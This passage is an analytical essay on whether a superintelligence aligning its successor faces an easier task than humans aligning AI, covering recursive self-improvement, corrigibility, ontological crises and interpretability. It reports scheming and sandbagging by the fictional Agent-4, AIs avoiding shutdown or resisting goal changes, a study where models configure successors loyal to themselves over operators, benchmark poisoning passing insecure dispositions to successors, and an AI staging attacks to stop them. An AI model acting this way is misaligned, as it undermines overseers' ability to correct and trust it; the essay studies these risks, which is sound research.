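# Whether a superintelligence aligning its successor has an easier task than humans aligning AI

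## The two tasks being compared

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence have, and act on, the goals its builders intend. Most writing on the subject concerns human builders, who may one day have to align a superintelligence. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, defines a superintelligence as an AI whose cognitive abilities are vastly better than any human expert's at practically every task. An AI could barely meet this definition and be far less powerful than the strongest agents anyone could build, so a world that already has one aligned superintelligence may still have to deal with the building of a second, stronger one.

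Suppose that humans succeed in aligning a superintelligence the first time, and that this system, the guardian, protects humanity. It may later have reason to upgrade or replace itself, perhaps because a danger has appeared that it cannot handle. It would then be in roughly the same position as its builders, about to make something more capable than itself and needing to get the new system's goals right. The predecessor is the system that does the aligning, the successor is the more capable system that it builds or becomes, and a handover is the step in which the predecessor passes its role and powers to the successor. Upgrading raises the same worry as replacement, since a system that rewrites itself deeply enough may end up with different goals. The question is whether the guardian's task is easier than the one its builders faced.

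### Good's machine and recursive self-improvement

The idea of machines that design their own successors goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a good enough machine could start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the machines' handling of the problem would determine whether the result was utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

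The better-known version came six years later, and Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints it. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This condition concerns the first machine, and Good does not ask in the passage whether the later machines would be docile too. Good does not predict their design either, writing in the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

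The process is now called recursive self-improvement. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, takes it to mean an AI system designing and creating a better one, which then does the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, which the company said no system could yet do. Parts of the work are already routine. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked a chatbot in a single prompt to train the largest language model it could. The chatbot did this without help, though the model it produced was far weaker than the chatbot itself.

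Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, define recursive self-improvement more narrowly and technically. They write a learning system as h = A(B, E), where E is the experience the system learns from, h is the resulting policy, or way of acting, and B is the system's inductive bias, the preferences that determine which policy it picks when many fit the experience equally well. Conventional machine learning typically fixes B in advance. Under recursive self-improvement, the system improves B on its own and also revises the function that updates B. A change to that function can make earlier safety checks worthless.

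Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which a fault passed from one version of an AI system to later ones. The experiment used Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both its own improvement procedure and a second agent that performs tasks. The experimenters poisoned the benchmark that guided the rewriting by adding tasks that used self-signed security certificates. The rewriting agent then added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Hyperagents is far from a superintelligence, and the fault came from outside, but the successors still acquired a disposition that their intended tasks did not call for.

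### How a system comes by its goals

Today's AI systems are neural networks, and what a network does depends on a huge collection of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network, not by hand. A program gives the network an example or a task, scores the output, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have scored better, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order, in which the network first learns to predict about an internet's worth of text, and its developers then train it to follow instructions and keep to a written specification of goals and rules. The developers can write the specification and train the network on it, but in the scenario they have no way to look inside the network and confirm that the training worked.

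Outer alignment concerns whether the training score rewards what the builders want. The fictional company in *AI 2027* trains its models to be honest, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, its training process also rewards claims that merely look honest. Inner alignment concerns which goal the network learns from training. Even if the score is faultless, the network may learn either the goal it was trained on or another that fits the training equally well. For example, a model might learn to be honest only about the sort of thing evaluators check, and its builders would see the same good results as if it were honest about everything. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when the learned goal departs from the intended one in new situations.

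A worse problem is scheming, in which a system pursues a hidden objective while appearing to cooperate. In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 mostly does its tasks as instructed, but deliberately underperforms on the alignment research that might expose it and plans to make its successor serve Agent-4 and ignore the written specification.

A guardian that trains its successor would face all of these problems, but it might not use training. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows that a trained AI may work out how to build a far more comprehensible kind of AI. Outer alignment would still be a problem, because someone would have to specify what the successor should want.

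### A doubt and a hope

The comparison has been used to question whether runaway self-improvement would happen. According to *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, an AI considering making itself smarter faces the same alignment problem as its builders, knows this, and will hold back unless it can guarantee that the improved version shares its goals. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, makes a related argument based on the AI's incentives. In a response to the *AI 2027* scenario, Gatlen suggests that Agent-4, an AI in the scenario, might be reluctant to build its successor without robust guarantees.

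Others hope that a superintelligence would have the easier task. Carlsmith wants the first superintelligence to be safe mainly so that it can help with the transition to advanced AI, which includes making the next generation of systems safe or reporting that it cannot. Anthropic thinks models may find alignment methods that humans have not found, or be wise enough to halt development if they fail. It considers it equally possible that the rare misalignments of current models will compound as the models build their successors.

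Most of what would help an aligned superintelligence pass on its goals to its successor would also help a misaligned one pass on its own.

### What "easier" means

Let P₁ be the chance that the humans' attempt produces an aligned guardian, and P₂ the chance that one handover by the guardian produces an aligned successor, by the same standard of success. The guardian's task counts as easier if P₂ is greater than P₁. It could be easier and still be a terrible gamble, for example if P₁ were 30 per cent and P₂ were 60 per cent. Even a high P₂ does not guarantee a good chance of success over a long series of handovers.

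The comparison must also hold both tasks to the same standard of success. Carlsmith counts the alignment problem as solved when people have built superintelligent agents, can safely draw on their main benefits, and have avoided a "loss of control", in which AIs seeking power against their designers' intentions become dominant and humans end up sidelined or dead. "Safety at all scales" is a stricter standard, which requires being able to continue safely to the most powerful agents possible. Holding humans to the first standard and the guardian to the second would make the guardian's task look harder only because the standards differ.

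One way to compare a superintelligence with the humans who built it is to give both the same problem, such as aligning a particular system, and see which is more likely to solve it. Carlsmith makes this comparison when he says that if a superintelligence tries its hardest and cannot work out how to scale further safely, humans would not have done better. That is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether the two actually face the same problem. They appear not to, because the superintelligence must align a stronger system than the one the humans aligned.

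A little notation keeps the two questions apart. Let A₀ be the humans' ability to align AI systems and A₁ the guardian's. Let D₁ be the difficulty of aligning the guardian and D₂ the difficulty of aligning its successor. If one scale can hold all four, and the chance of success rises with ability minus difficulty, then the guardian's task is easier exactly when

A₁ − A₀ > D₂ − D₁.

The guardian has a better chance than humans only if its ability to align has grown by more than the difficulty has. If both have grown by the same amount, its chance is the same, even though it is a far better researcher. This scale is crude because difficulty probably depends on the capability gap between the successor and whoever judges it, as well as on the successor's own level. That is one reason some writers place their hopes in a chain of small steps.

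Nobody has measured these quantities for a superintelligence. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a related case, in which AIs only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety work do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors. It compares the research effort needed to keep AIs of a given capability safe to rely on with the effort needed to reach that capability. The safety effort could be negligible by comparison, or ten times as large. Redwood Research expects the ratio to become small eventually, partly because it expects safety work to gain more than capability work from extra thinking relative to extra computing power, and thinking should become abundant as AI advances. It acknowledges, though, that safety could remain hard to advance relative to capability. Its tentative personal estimate is that, given a good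 start, such AIs would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, Agent-3 more or less tries to align its successor, Agent-4, to the specification. It fails for reasons like those behind the human staff's failure: it cannot tell success from failure well enough, and the decision-makers are too unwilling to give up performance for safety. Only the first problem carries over to a guardian, because Agent-3 is itself misaligned and works for a company in a race.

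### The argument and its gap

The case for "easier" runs as follows.

1. The guardian can read itself: it has full access to its own weights and code.
2. It is a better alignment researcher than any human.
3. It has time, because nothing forces it to hand over by a certain date.
4. It has no rivals who will build something stronger first if it is careful.
5. Therefore it is likelier to align its successor than humans were to align it.

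An AI with access to its own weights does not necessarily understand them. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that today's AIs understand their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons. The third and fourth premises are more about the guardian's circumstances than about the guardian itself. The AIs that Redwood Research has in mind still face competing projects and foreign adversaries, and may have to secure more time for themselves.

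Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the added difficulty of aligning the successor is smaller than the guardian's added ability. The four premises cover only how able the guardian is and how much of that ability it can apply to the work. Three obstacles could make the added difficulty larger. The first is the successor's greater capability, which may let it find options that the guardian never considered. The second is verification, because the guardian has to judge a stronger mind that may know what the guardian is looking for, as Agent-4 does with Agent-3. The third is training, which may instil the wrong goals however good the guardian's intentions are. These obstacles affect one another. Verification gets harder as the capability gap widens, while a guardian that could verify reliably would have less to fear from training, since it could discard the failures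 and try again.

Salib argues that an improved AI would threaten the original AI much as superhuman AI threatens humans. On this view, a superintelligence aligning its successor is in no better position than the humans who built it were.

The comparison assumes throughout that the guardian starts out aligned, which is a large assumption. Conitzer observes that if humans hand all later alignment work to an AI, creating that AI is the last alignment work they do, and he doubts that they can do it well without a clearer idea of the scenarios they are preparing for. A misaligned guardian could have every advantage on the list and use them all to preserve the wrong goals, because an AI that repairs itself repairs what it regards as flaws. The assumption covers only the guardian's initial goals. The guardian could still make mistakes about its successor, and P₁ could still be low, since people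 sometimes succeed at things they were likely to fail at.

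## Which goals the successor is meant to have

A superintelligence that starts out aligned may still have a small error in its goals, and a successor that matched it perfectly would have the same error. A handover can therefore achieve fidelity, meaning that the successor's goals match its predecessor's, without achieving correctness, meaning that the successor's goals match what is good for humanity.

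Let G stand for the goals that would be good for humanity, G₁ for the guardian's goals and G₂ for the successor's, and let d measure how far apart two sets of goals are. If d behaves like ordinary distance, then

d(G₂, G) ≤ d(G₂, G₁) + d(G₁, G).

The first term on the right is the error introduced in the handover, and the second is the error the guardian began with. A perfectly faithful handover makes the first term zero but leaves the second unchanged. To do better, the guardian would have to give the successor goals that differ from its own in the right direction, so it would need a way to find out where its own goals are wrong.

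### Why preserving goals could be easier

Humans had to put human values into a machine that had none. Nobody had written those values down in full, people disagreed about them, and checking the machine's answers against them took human time. The guardian already has the goals it wants the successor to have, in a form that works in a machine. It can ask itself and the successor the same question and compare the answers, millions of times if necessary. It can use its own judgements as the standard, so it doesn't need a theory of human flourishing first.

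The superintelligence already has the goals it wants its successor to have, which is an advantage. But if those goals are spread through weights it cannot read, it may be no better at writing them down than people were. It can compare its successor's answers with its own, but only on the questions it thinks to ask, and goals that refer to the agent itself do not copy straightforwardly. Still, humans had neither a description of the target nor a working example of it, and the superintelligence at least has the example, which I would rather have than the description.

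### An error that grows with power

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans whose purpose is to serve ants. They have a drive to kill anteaters, which gives them deep satisfaction. This drive serves the ants well while the humans have only spears. Later the humans learn to farm anteaters, and they release the animals beside the colonies to hunt them. Sometimes an anteater eats a great many ants before the humans kill it.

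Conitzer gives no figures, but invented ones illustrate the change. Suppose 100 wild anteaters reach the colonies each year, and each would eat 10,000 ants if nobody stopped it. Humans with spears kill all 100 and save a million ants. Humans with farms release a million anteaters a year, and one in a hundred eats 10,000 ants before it dies. The drive is the same in both stages, but in the second the anteaters eat 100 million ants a year.

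While the humans have only spears, they would act the same way whether their goal was to kill anteaters or to protect ants, so watching them cannot reveal which goal they have. A guardian's goal could have a similar error. Suppose it gives some credit for each attack on humanity the guardian stops, as well as for people being safe. If the guardian cannot stage an attack without being caught, it behaves just as a correct guardian would. A successor that inherited exactly the same goal but could stage untraceable attacks would have a reason to stage them so that it could stop them.

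The ants could not have foreseen the farms, and Conitzer adds that nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. A guardian is better placed, since it may foresee much of what its successor could do. But that foresight would help only if the guardian also regarded the result as bad.

### Which flaws an AI would repair

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that greater intelligence would lead an AI to correct such errors. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that an AI can judge its drives only by its other drives, and that its preferences about its own preferences are no more likely to be kind than the rest. Some people who are torn between spite and harmony choose harmony as they grow wiser, but other minds need not. Reflection could also remove something good. An AI with a drive like human curiosity might decide to replace it with a more efficient calculation of what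 information is worth.

Their argument is mainly about AIs that never cared about human welfare. A guardian does care, so it would consider a drive a flaw if it saw the drive hurting people. The argument is stronger for errors in the guardian's idea of what hurts people, because the guardian may have no other standard to check that idea against. Even noticing the harm may not be enough, since Conitzer's humans are genuinely sad about the ants that the farmed anteaters eat but keep farming anyway.

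### Fixed values or deference to humans

Paul Christiano is more hopeful about AIs that are only partly aligned. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an AI corrigible if, among other things, it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes and stay in control. Agents generally prefer to build agents that share their own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences persists or gets worse. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build agents that share its overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows the overseer would want the approximation to improve. Redwood Research's idea of a basin of good deference extends this hope to competence and wisdom.

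The guardian could therefore either act on fixed values or pursue whatever humans want and accept their correction. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* calls the first kind "sovereign", meaning an AI so good that nobody would ever want to stop or redirect it. A sovereign AI treats a human command as evidence about what people want, but does not have to obey it.

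A guardian with fixed values must pass on all of them, including how to trade them off in situations that have never come up. It can check the successor by comparing the successor's choices with its own. If the choices always match, the guardian has evidence that it passed on its values accurately, but the comparison cannot reveal an error that both systems share.

A guardian that defers to people has less to pass on. Its successor needs to understand correctly whose wishes count and what it means for those people to want something, and it must be willing to be stopped and changed. The guardian can order the successor to stop and see whether it does, or ask it about its work and compare the answers with the records. People can take part in these checks and can also correct the guardian, which gives them a chance to find errors that the guardian would not have recognised as errors.

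Christiano thinks much of this is easy to learn. An AI does not need a very accurate model of people to predict that they would object to being misled, and its predictions should improve as it gets smarter. He grants that the argument applies mostly to situations like those in training, and that learned corrigibility does not protect against failures of reliability. The 2022 essay *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* discusses whether human values might have the same self-correcting tendency. If they did, a guardian with fixed values would also have some protection.

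Deference can conflict with the AI's other goals. An AI cannot achieve its goals after being shut down, so most goals give it a reason to avoid shutdown, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) explains. Partly learned goals often also give it a reason to resist further changes to them. Goals that look at most one step ahead avoid much of this problem but lead to worse performance, and a guardian that has to plan for humanity's safety could hardly rely on such goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* offers a method for turning nearly any goal into a version that accepts changes without losing performance. The method uses the agent's predictions of the reward it would get if it could prevent updates without penalty.

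An AI might also reason its way out of deference. *“This is a conjunction of a million things” type arguments are not automatically persuasive* describes an AI that wants to help S but also cares about B. It settles the conflict by deciding to help S unless S tries to hurt B. The exception seems harmless because S will probably never try, but the AI is no longer corrigible. The writer admits this is a made-up story and says the original argument for corrigibility seems to rest on one too. That seems fair, and neither story is much evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

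It also matters who corrects the AI. A comment on Christiano's essay points out that an AI enforcing a treaty between two parties cannot take corrections from either of them. A guardian of all humanity would often be in that position, and would need to answer to some institution above the parties.

Conitzer's story has a version of each kind of guardian. In one scenario, humans treat the Ant Hill as a sacred concept that they may not modify. They fill other planets with laboratories to defend the ants, but never take the ants into space, because that would mean changing the hills. In another, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. Its members disagree, and the ants cannot resolve the disagreement. The Council might decide simply to maximise something like the ants' pleasure minus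 their pain, but Conitzer thinks this would reflect the Council's views more than the ants'.

Deference therefore makes the guardian's handover easier partly because humans take back some of the work. It helps most where people can still understand the choices they are asked about. It also cannot bring the successor closer to G than people's own wishes are, unless people later correct those wishes too.

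### When the successor has different concepts

Both kinds of goal refer to things in the world, such as people, harm or consent. A more capable successor may have a better model of the world in which some of these things have no exact counterpart. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the model an agent uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. If the agent replaces its ontology, a goal defined in the old one may no longer be well defined.

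De Blanc's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, or at all, and it is no longer obvious how to evaluate a given state. One way round the problem is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, since the set of possible perceptions does not change. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world, not about a signal that the agent might manipulate.

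He proposes translating the goal instead. Let O₀ be the old ontology, O₁ the new one, and U the utility function that gives each state in O₀ a value. The agent looks for a map φ from each state in O₁ to a probability distribution over states in O₀. It can then value a new state by translating it back and applying the old function, which gives U∘φ. To choose φ, the agent also looks for a map in the other direction and adjusts both until each model, once translated, matches the other's predictions as closely as possible.

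De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, his method matched the new ends to the old ends and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old interior squares. The translated goal gave a value of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other square, which is what most people would expect.

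The result is less satisfying if the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left. The same map then gives the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The old goal had no half-values, and it doesn't determine whether the middle square should count. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states and becomes impractical to compute for large ones.

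Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* when one agent's concept is certain to have a counterpart in another's model. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different internal variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he uses, if and only if she could work hers out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. This is necessary because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

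Temperature passes the test because an agent can learn it from either of two separate portions of a gas at equilibrium, and once the agent knows it, the details of one portion give no further information about the other. De Blanc's agent could therefore expect its concept of temperature to survive, so long as the old and new physics agree about the gas. It is much less clear that consent or a good life would pass. Some concepts may refer to nothing. Conitzer mentions the difficulty an AI would face if it served people who care about ghosts and found out that there are none. Even where a concept has a counterpart, the theorem does not ensure that the successor's goal refers to it.

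A guardian with fixed values has to decide for itself which translation is right. A deferring guardian can ask people, but it has to use concepts they understand, and the concept of "what people want" also needs translating. The humans who built the guardian faced this problem too. Whether the guardian's version is harder depends on how much the successor's picture of the world differs from the guardian's.

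### How present models would configure a successor

Two 2026 studies gave language models hypothetical choices about a successor. Comparing models that differ only in their training can show how that training changes the stated choice, but not whether a model would act the same way with real power over a successor. The questions also assume that the chosen configuration will work, so they concern the predecessor's preferences, not its ability to achieve them.

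In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on different accounts of what "I" refers to. They taught one version of each model that it was its weights, and other versions that they were a running process, a model family, an objective or a set of preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues, filtered to remove any statement of desires, intentions or values.

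Hao and Ho then told each version that it was developing a more capable successor at its operator's request, and that it would retire once the successor was running. It could train the successor to see itself as the model's continuation, as a separate individual that puts the model's instructions above the operator's, or as a separate individual that takes instructions from the operator. They sampled 192 answers from each version. The table gives the average percentage shares over the five models.

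| What "I" refers to | Continuation | Subordinate to the model | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 4 | 0 | 96 |
| Weights | 11 | 4 | 85 |
| Running process | 10 | 4 | 86 |
| Model family | 48 | 8 | 43 |
| Objective | 44 | 10 | 46 |
| Preferences | 43 | 17 | 41 |

Hao and Ho describe choosing continuation as going against the operator's instruction, but the scenario contains no instruction about how to configure the successor and leaves the decision to the model. The continuation option also does not specify whose orders the successor would follow. Choosing the subordinate option is the clearer sign of a model putting itself above its operator, and the rate of that choice rose from 0 to at most 17 per cent.

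In a second scenario, which is closer to the problem of inherited error, the models could change the mix of material used to train their successor. In 67 to 88 per cent of answers, they devoted half of the mix to their own account of what "I" means, even though the experimenters had assigned these accounts arbitrarily.

In a third scenario, the five models without added training gave the successor their own current preferences in 98 per cent of answers. When they answered for an unrelated system's successor, each kept that system's preferences in at least 88 per cent of answers, so they may favour leaving things as they are rather than being strongly attached to their own goals. The trained versions come from a single training run per model, and every question forced a choice among fixed options.

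To study how models are affected by what they read about AI, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small language models (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. One of their test questions comes from the passage in *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 works out how to align its successor to itself. The model must choose whether its successor will be faithful to the developers' specification or only appear to follow it while being loyal to the model's own values.

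The published rates cover all the questions drawn from articles and similar texts, not just the one about successors. Models trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Adding documents about misaligned AIs raised this to 51 per cent, and adding documents about aligned AIs lowered it to 9 per cent, although the added text was about 1 per cent of the training data. Many of the added documents described situations very similar to those in the test questions. One is a synopsis of an invented film in which an AI decides to pass good values on to its successors.

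The aligned text also lowered the rate from 40 to 6 per cent on textbook questions for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents, so the models were not just repeating what they had read. The misaligned text made no difference on those questions. After the same assistant training, and when prompted to behave well, the model trained on ordinary web text had a rate of 34 per cent, and the one trained with added aligned text had a rate of 9 per cent.

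## What access to its own weights and code gives

The case for "easier" assumed that the guardian can read itself because it has full access to its own weights and code. "Full access" could mean several things. An AI holds its weights if it has the file and can run it, copy it and restore an earlier version. It understands them if it can work out from the numbers what the system would do and why. It can edit them if it can change one disposition and predict that the others will stay the same.

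Anyone who has a network's weights can find out what it does in a given situation by putting it in that situation and watching. Someone who understands the weights can also predict what the network would do in situations that nobody has tried, such as one in which it could seize power and nobody could stop it. Editing the weights means finding a change that alters the network's behavior in the intended way and in no other.

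Human developers already have the weights and code of the systems they align. The code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it would look the same whether the weights gave the system good goals or terrible ones. So a superintelligence gains no advantage over its builders merely by having its own weights and code. Any advantage has to come from understanding them better than its builders did, or from being able to copy the working example of the right goals that the weights contain.

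### Four ways an AI could improve itself

Salib considers four ways an AI could make itself more capable and asks whether its goals would survive each one. In his example, the original system, AI1, makes paper clips, and AI2 is the improved version.

In the simplest case, AI1 trains a separate AI2 on a copy of its own objective function, the formula that scored AI1 during training. AI1 can do this because the formula is ordinary code that it can find and copy. But the copy can make AI2 a rival. Suppose the formula rewards AI1 for c₁, the number of clips AI1 makes. The copy then rewards AI2 for c₂, the number AI2 makes, so the two systems compete for steel. AI2 will probably win because it is more capable. If the formula counted c₁ + c₂ for both systems, they would have the same objective.

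Salib expects most learned goals to refer to the agent itself in this way. An AI would learn very little from a formula that rewarded it whenever anyone in the world made a paper clip, so developers reward it for what it does itself, and the goals it learns will tend to have the same form. A guardian might likewise have learned to want to be the one who keeps people safe, when its builders only meant it to want people to be safe. The two goals would be hard to tell apart before a handover, but then a guardian that wants to be the protector has a reason to keep its job, and a successor with a copy of that goal has a reason to push the guardian aside.

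Some of the guardian's goals that refer to itself should refer to the successor once copied. If the guardian stops whenever people tell it to, its successor should stop when people tell the successor to. If the successor cared only about whether the guardian stopped, that goal wouldn't make the successor itself stop. The guardian therefore has to decide, for each goal, whom the successor's version should refer to, and it can't do that without knowing what its goals are.

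AI1 could avoid the rivalry by sharing its objective function with AI2, so that a single running copy returns one score for both. The two systems could exist side by side, or AI1 could retrain itself and become AI2. Salib objects that AI2 could still learn a different goal from the same function, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. In his example, AI1 earned its rewards by bending metal into the shape of a paper clip, and now cares about bending. AI2 discovers that casting is more efficient, gets higher scores and comes to care about casting. AI1 would see AI2 as a dangerous failure despite its higher scores, because the objective function never included bending.

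The guardian has the goals its builders wanted, but if those goals are only loosely tied to its training objective, training a successor on the same objective does not pass them on. Retraining the guardian's own weights instead would at least start from good goals. However, the training that makes the system more capable also changes the weights that hold those goals.

Both methods could add as much capability as training can produce. Salib's other two methods involve no training, so everything in the weights carries over, including goals that nobody can read.

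AI1 could make millions of exact copies of itself, which would give it more workers but none cleverer than AI1. Goals that refer to the agent also cause trouble here. If AI1 wants to maximise the metal that AI1 bends, each copy wants to maximise its own bending, so AI1 has created millions of competitors. Salib adds that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways their members do not intend. A guardian could reduce both risks by giving each copy a limited task and deleting it afterwards, unless the guardian's goals made the copies resist.

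Or AI1 could keep its weights and run them on faster hardware. Salib regards this as a limited and fairly low-risk improvement, partly because AI1 might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people could notice. He still thinks new priorities could emerge. A simulated human brain running at very high speed would solve problems differently from the original person, face different opportunity costs and find the slow physical world hard to deal with. At a thousand times normal speed, an hour's conversation with a person would take up about six weeks of the guardian's working time. A guardian that used to consult people before acting might start to do so less. Its weights (w in the notation above) would be the same, but it would face situations (x) that its training never covered.

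Running faster and copying itself might still be enough for the guardian to handle many dangers. At a thousand times normal speed, it does a year's work in under nine hours, and a million copies can each search for an answer in a different place. If that solves the problem, the guardian does not need a successor yet, so it avoids the risk of a botched handover for now. But to reach an idea that no amount of time or help from its copies would produce, it needs different weights or a different kind of system, and then its goals are at risk again.

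### When the two tasks would be equally hard

Salib concludes that aligning an AI is roughly as hard for another AI as it is for humans. An AI can read its own objective function, but its real goals are scattered across billions of weights. It would have to interpret those goals fully before it could give them to its successor, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, is one of the main hurdles for humans too. In a footnote, he limits the claim about scattered goals to current machine-learning methods. The argument therefore gives little reason to think that an AI would face the same difficulty if it could read its own goals or build its successor in some other way.

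Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It* describes a fictional AI called Sable, in roughly AI1's position, that at first cannot improve itself without changing its goals. Because Sable is fictional, it illustrates the difficulty but is not evidence for it. The book's online material predicts that AIs will eventually overcome this difficulty and be able to change themselves freely, perhaps because they become smart enough to understand and edit their own weights. If so, the change would come from the AI's growing ability, since it could have had access to its weights all along.

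The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests, without arguing for it at length, that an AI may find it easier than a human would to interpret another AI, because the two might "think" in the same language. There is some evidence that a similar network can help. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated a language model's activations (the numbers that pass through the network while it works) into English. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Closer reconstructions earned a higher reward, so the description had to carry information about the activation.

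This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, but in tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with these descriptions were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without them.

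The human developers got this benefit without being AIs themselves because they could use a copy of the network as a translator. A guardian could use the same method, but it would have to choose its translator. A copy of the successor would represent things as the successor does, but the guardian would be relying on a system that started from the successor's weights. A copy of the guardian would be easier to trust, but it might be unable to translate concepts that only the successor has.

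### How readable networks are in 2026

Much of the recent work on reading networks concerns neurons, small units that each take in many numbers and put out one. A neuron "fires" when its output is far from zero. Researchers found neurons that fired for apparently unrelated things, most famously one that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This led them to doubt that every neuron responds to one thing a person could describe, which would have made reading a network long but fairly straightforward work. The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, meaning that a network with too few neurons for its concepts packs unrelated concepts into the same ones.

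In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. The cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report. Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one job and expanded from there. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

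Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the exact percentages depend on how weak a firing is included and what is considered a single job.

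In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the parts of the network they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using the description, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage made the neuron fire or was random text. Some neurons, however, had several unrelated meanings.

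*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. The meaning of a neuron's output also stayed roughly the same across most of the network's layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, and making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing a lot of them, but the neurons involved were generally related to the fact.

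These results weaken Salib's premise that whatever a network learns stays in a black box, but they do not yet amount to reading a network's goal. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent, because someone could know what nearly every neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons together produce a decision.

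The unexplained 2 to 4 per cent could also matter. In a network with a million poles, it would be 20,000 to 40,000 poles. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard grammar test. A goal of protecting humanity is presumably more complicated than grammar, but a hidden exception to that goal might be no more complicated than grammar.

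There is also more to read in a larger network. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needs, for each word or piece of a word, to keep prediction error from rising more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons. A guardian reading a larger successor would probably have more to read than its own builders had when they read the guardian. Since AI agents can already write the descriptions, the amount of reading may not be a serious obstacle for a superintelligence.

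### Making a change and predicting its effect

A guardian that could reliably edit weights might not need to train its successor's goals. It could copy itself, improve the parts that limit its abilities and leave its goals alone. This would be the greatest benefit of access, and it would directly answer Salib's objection.

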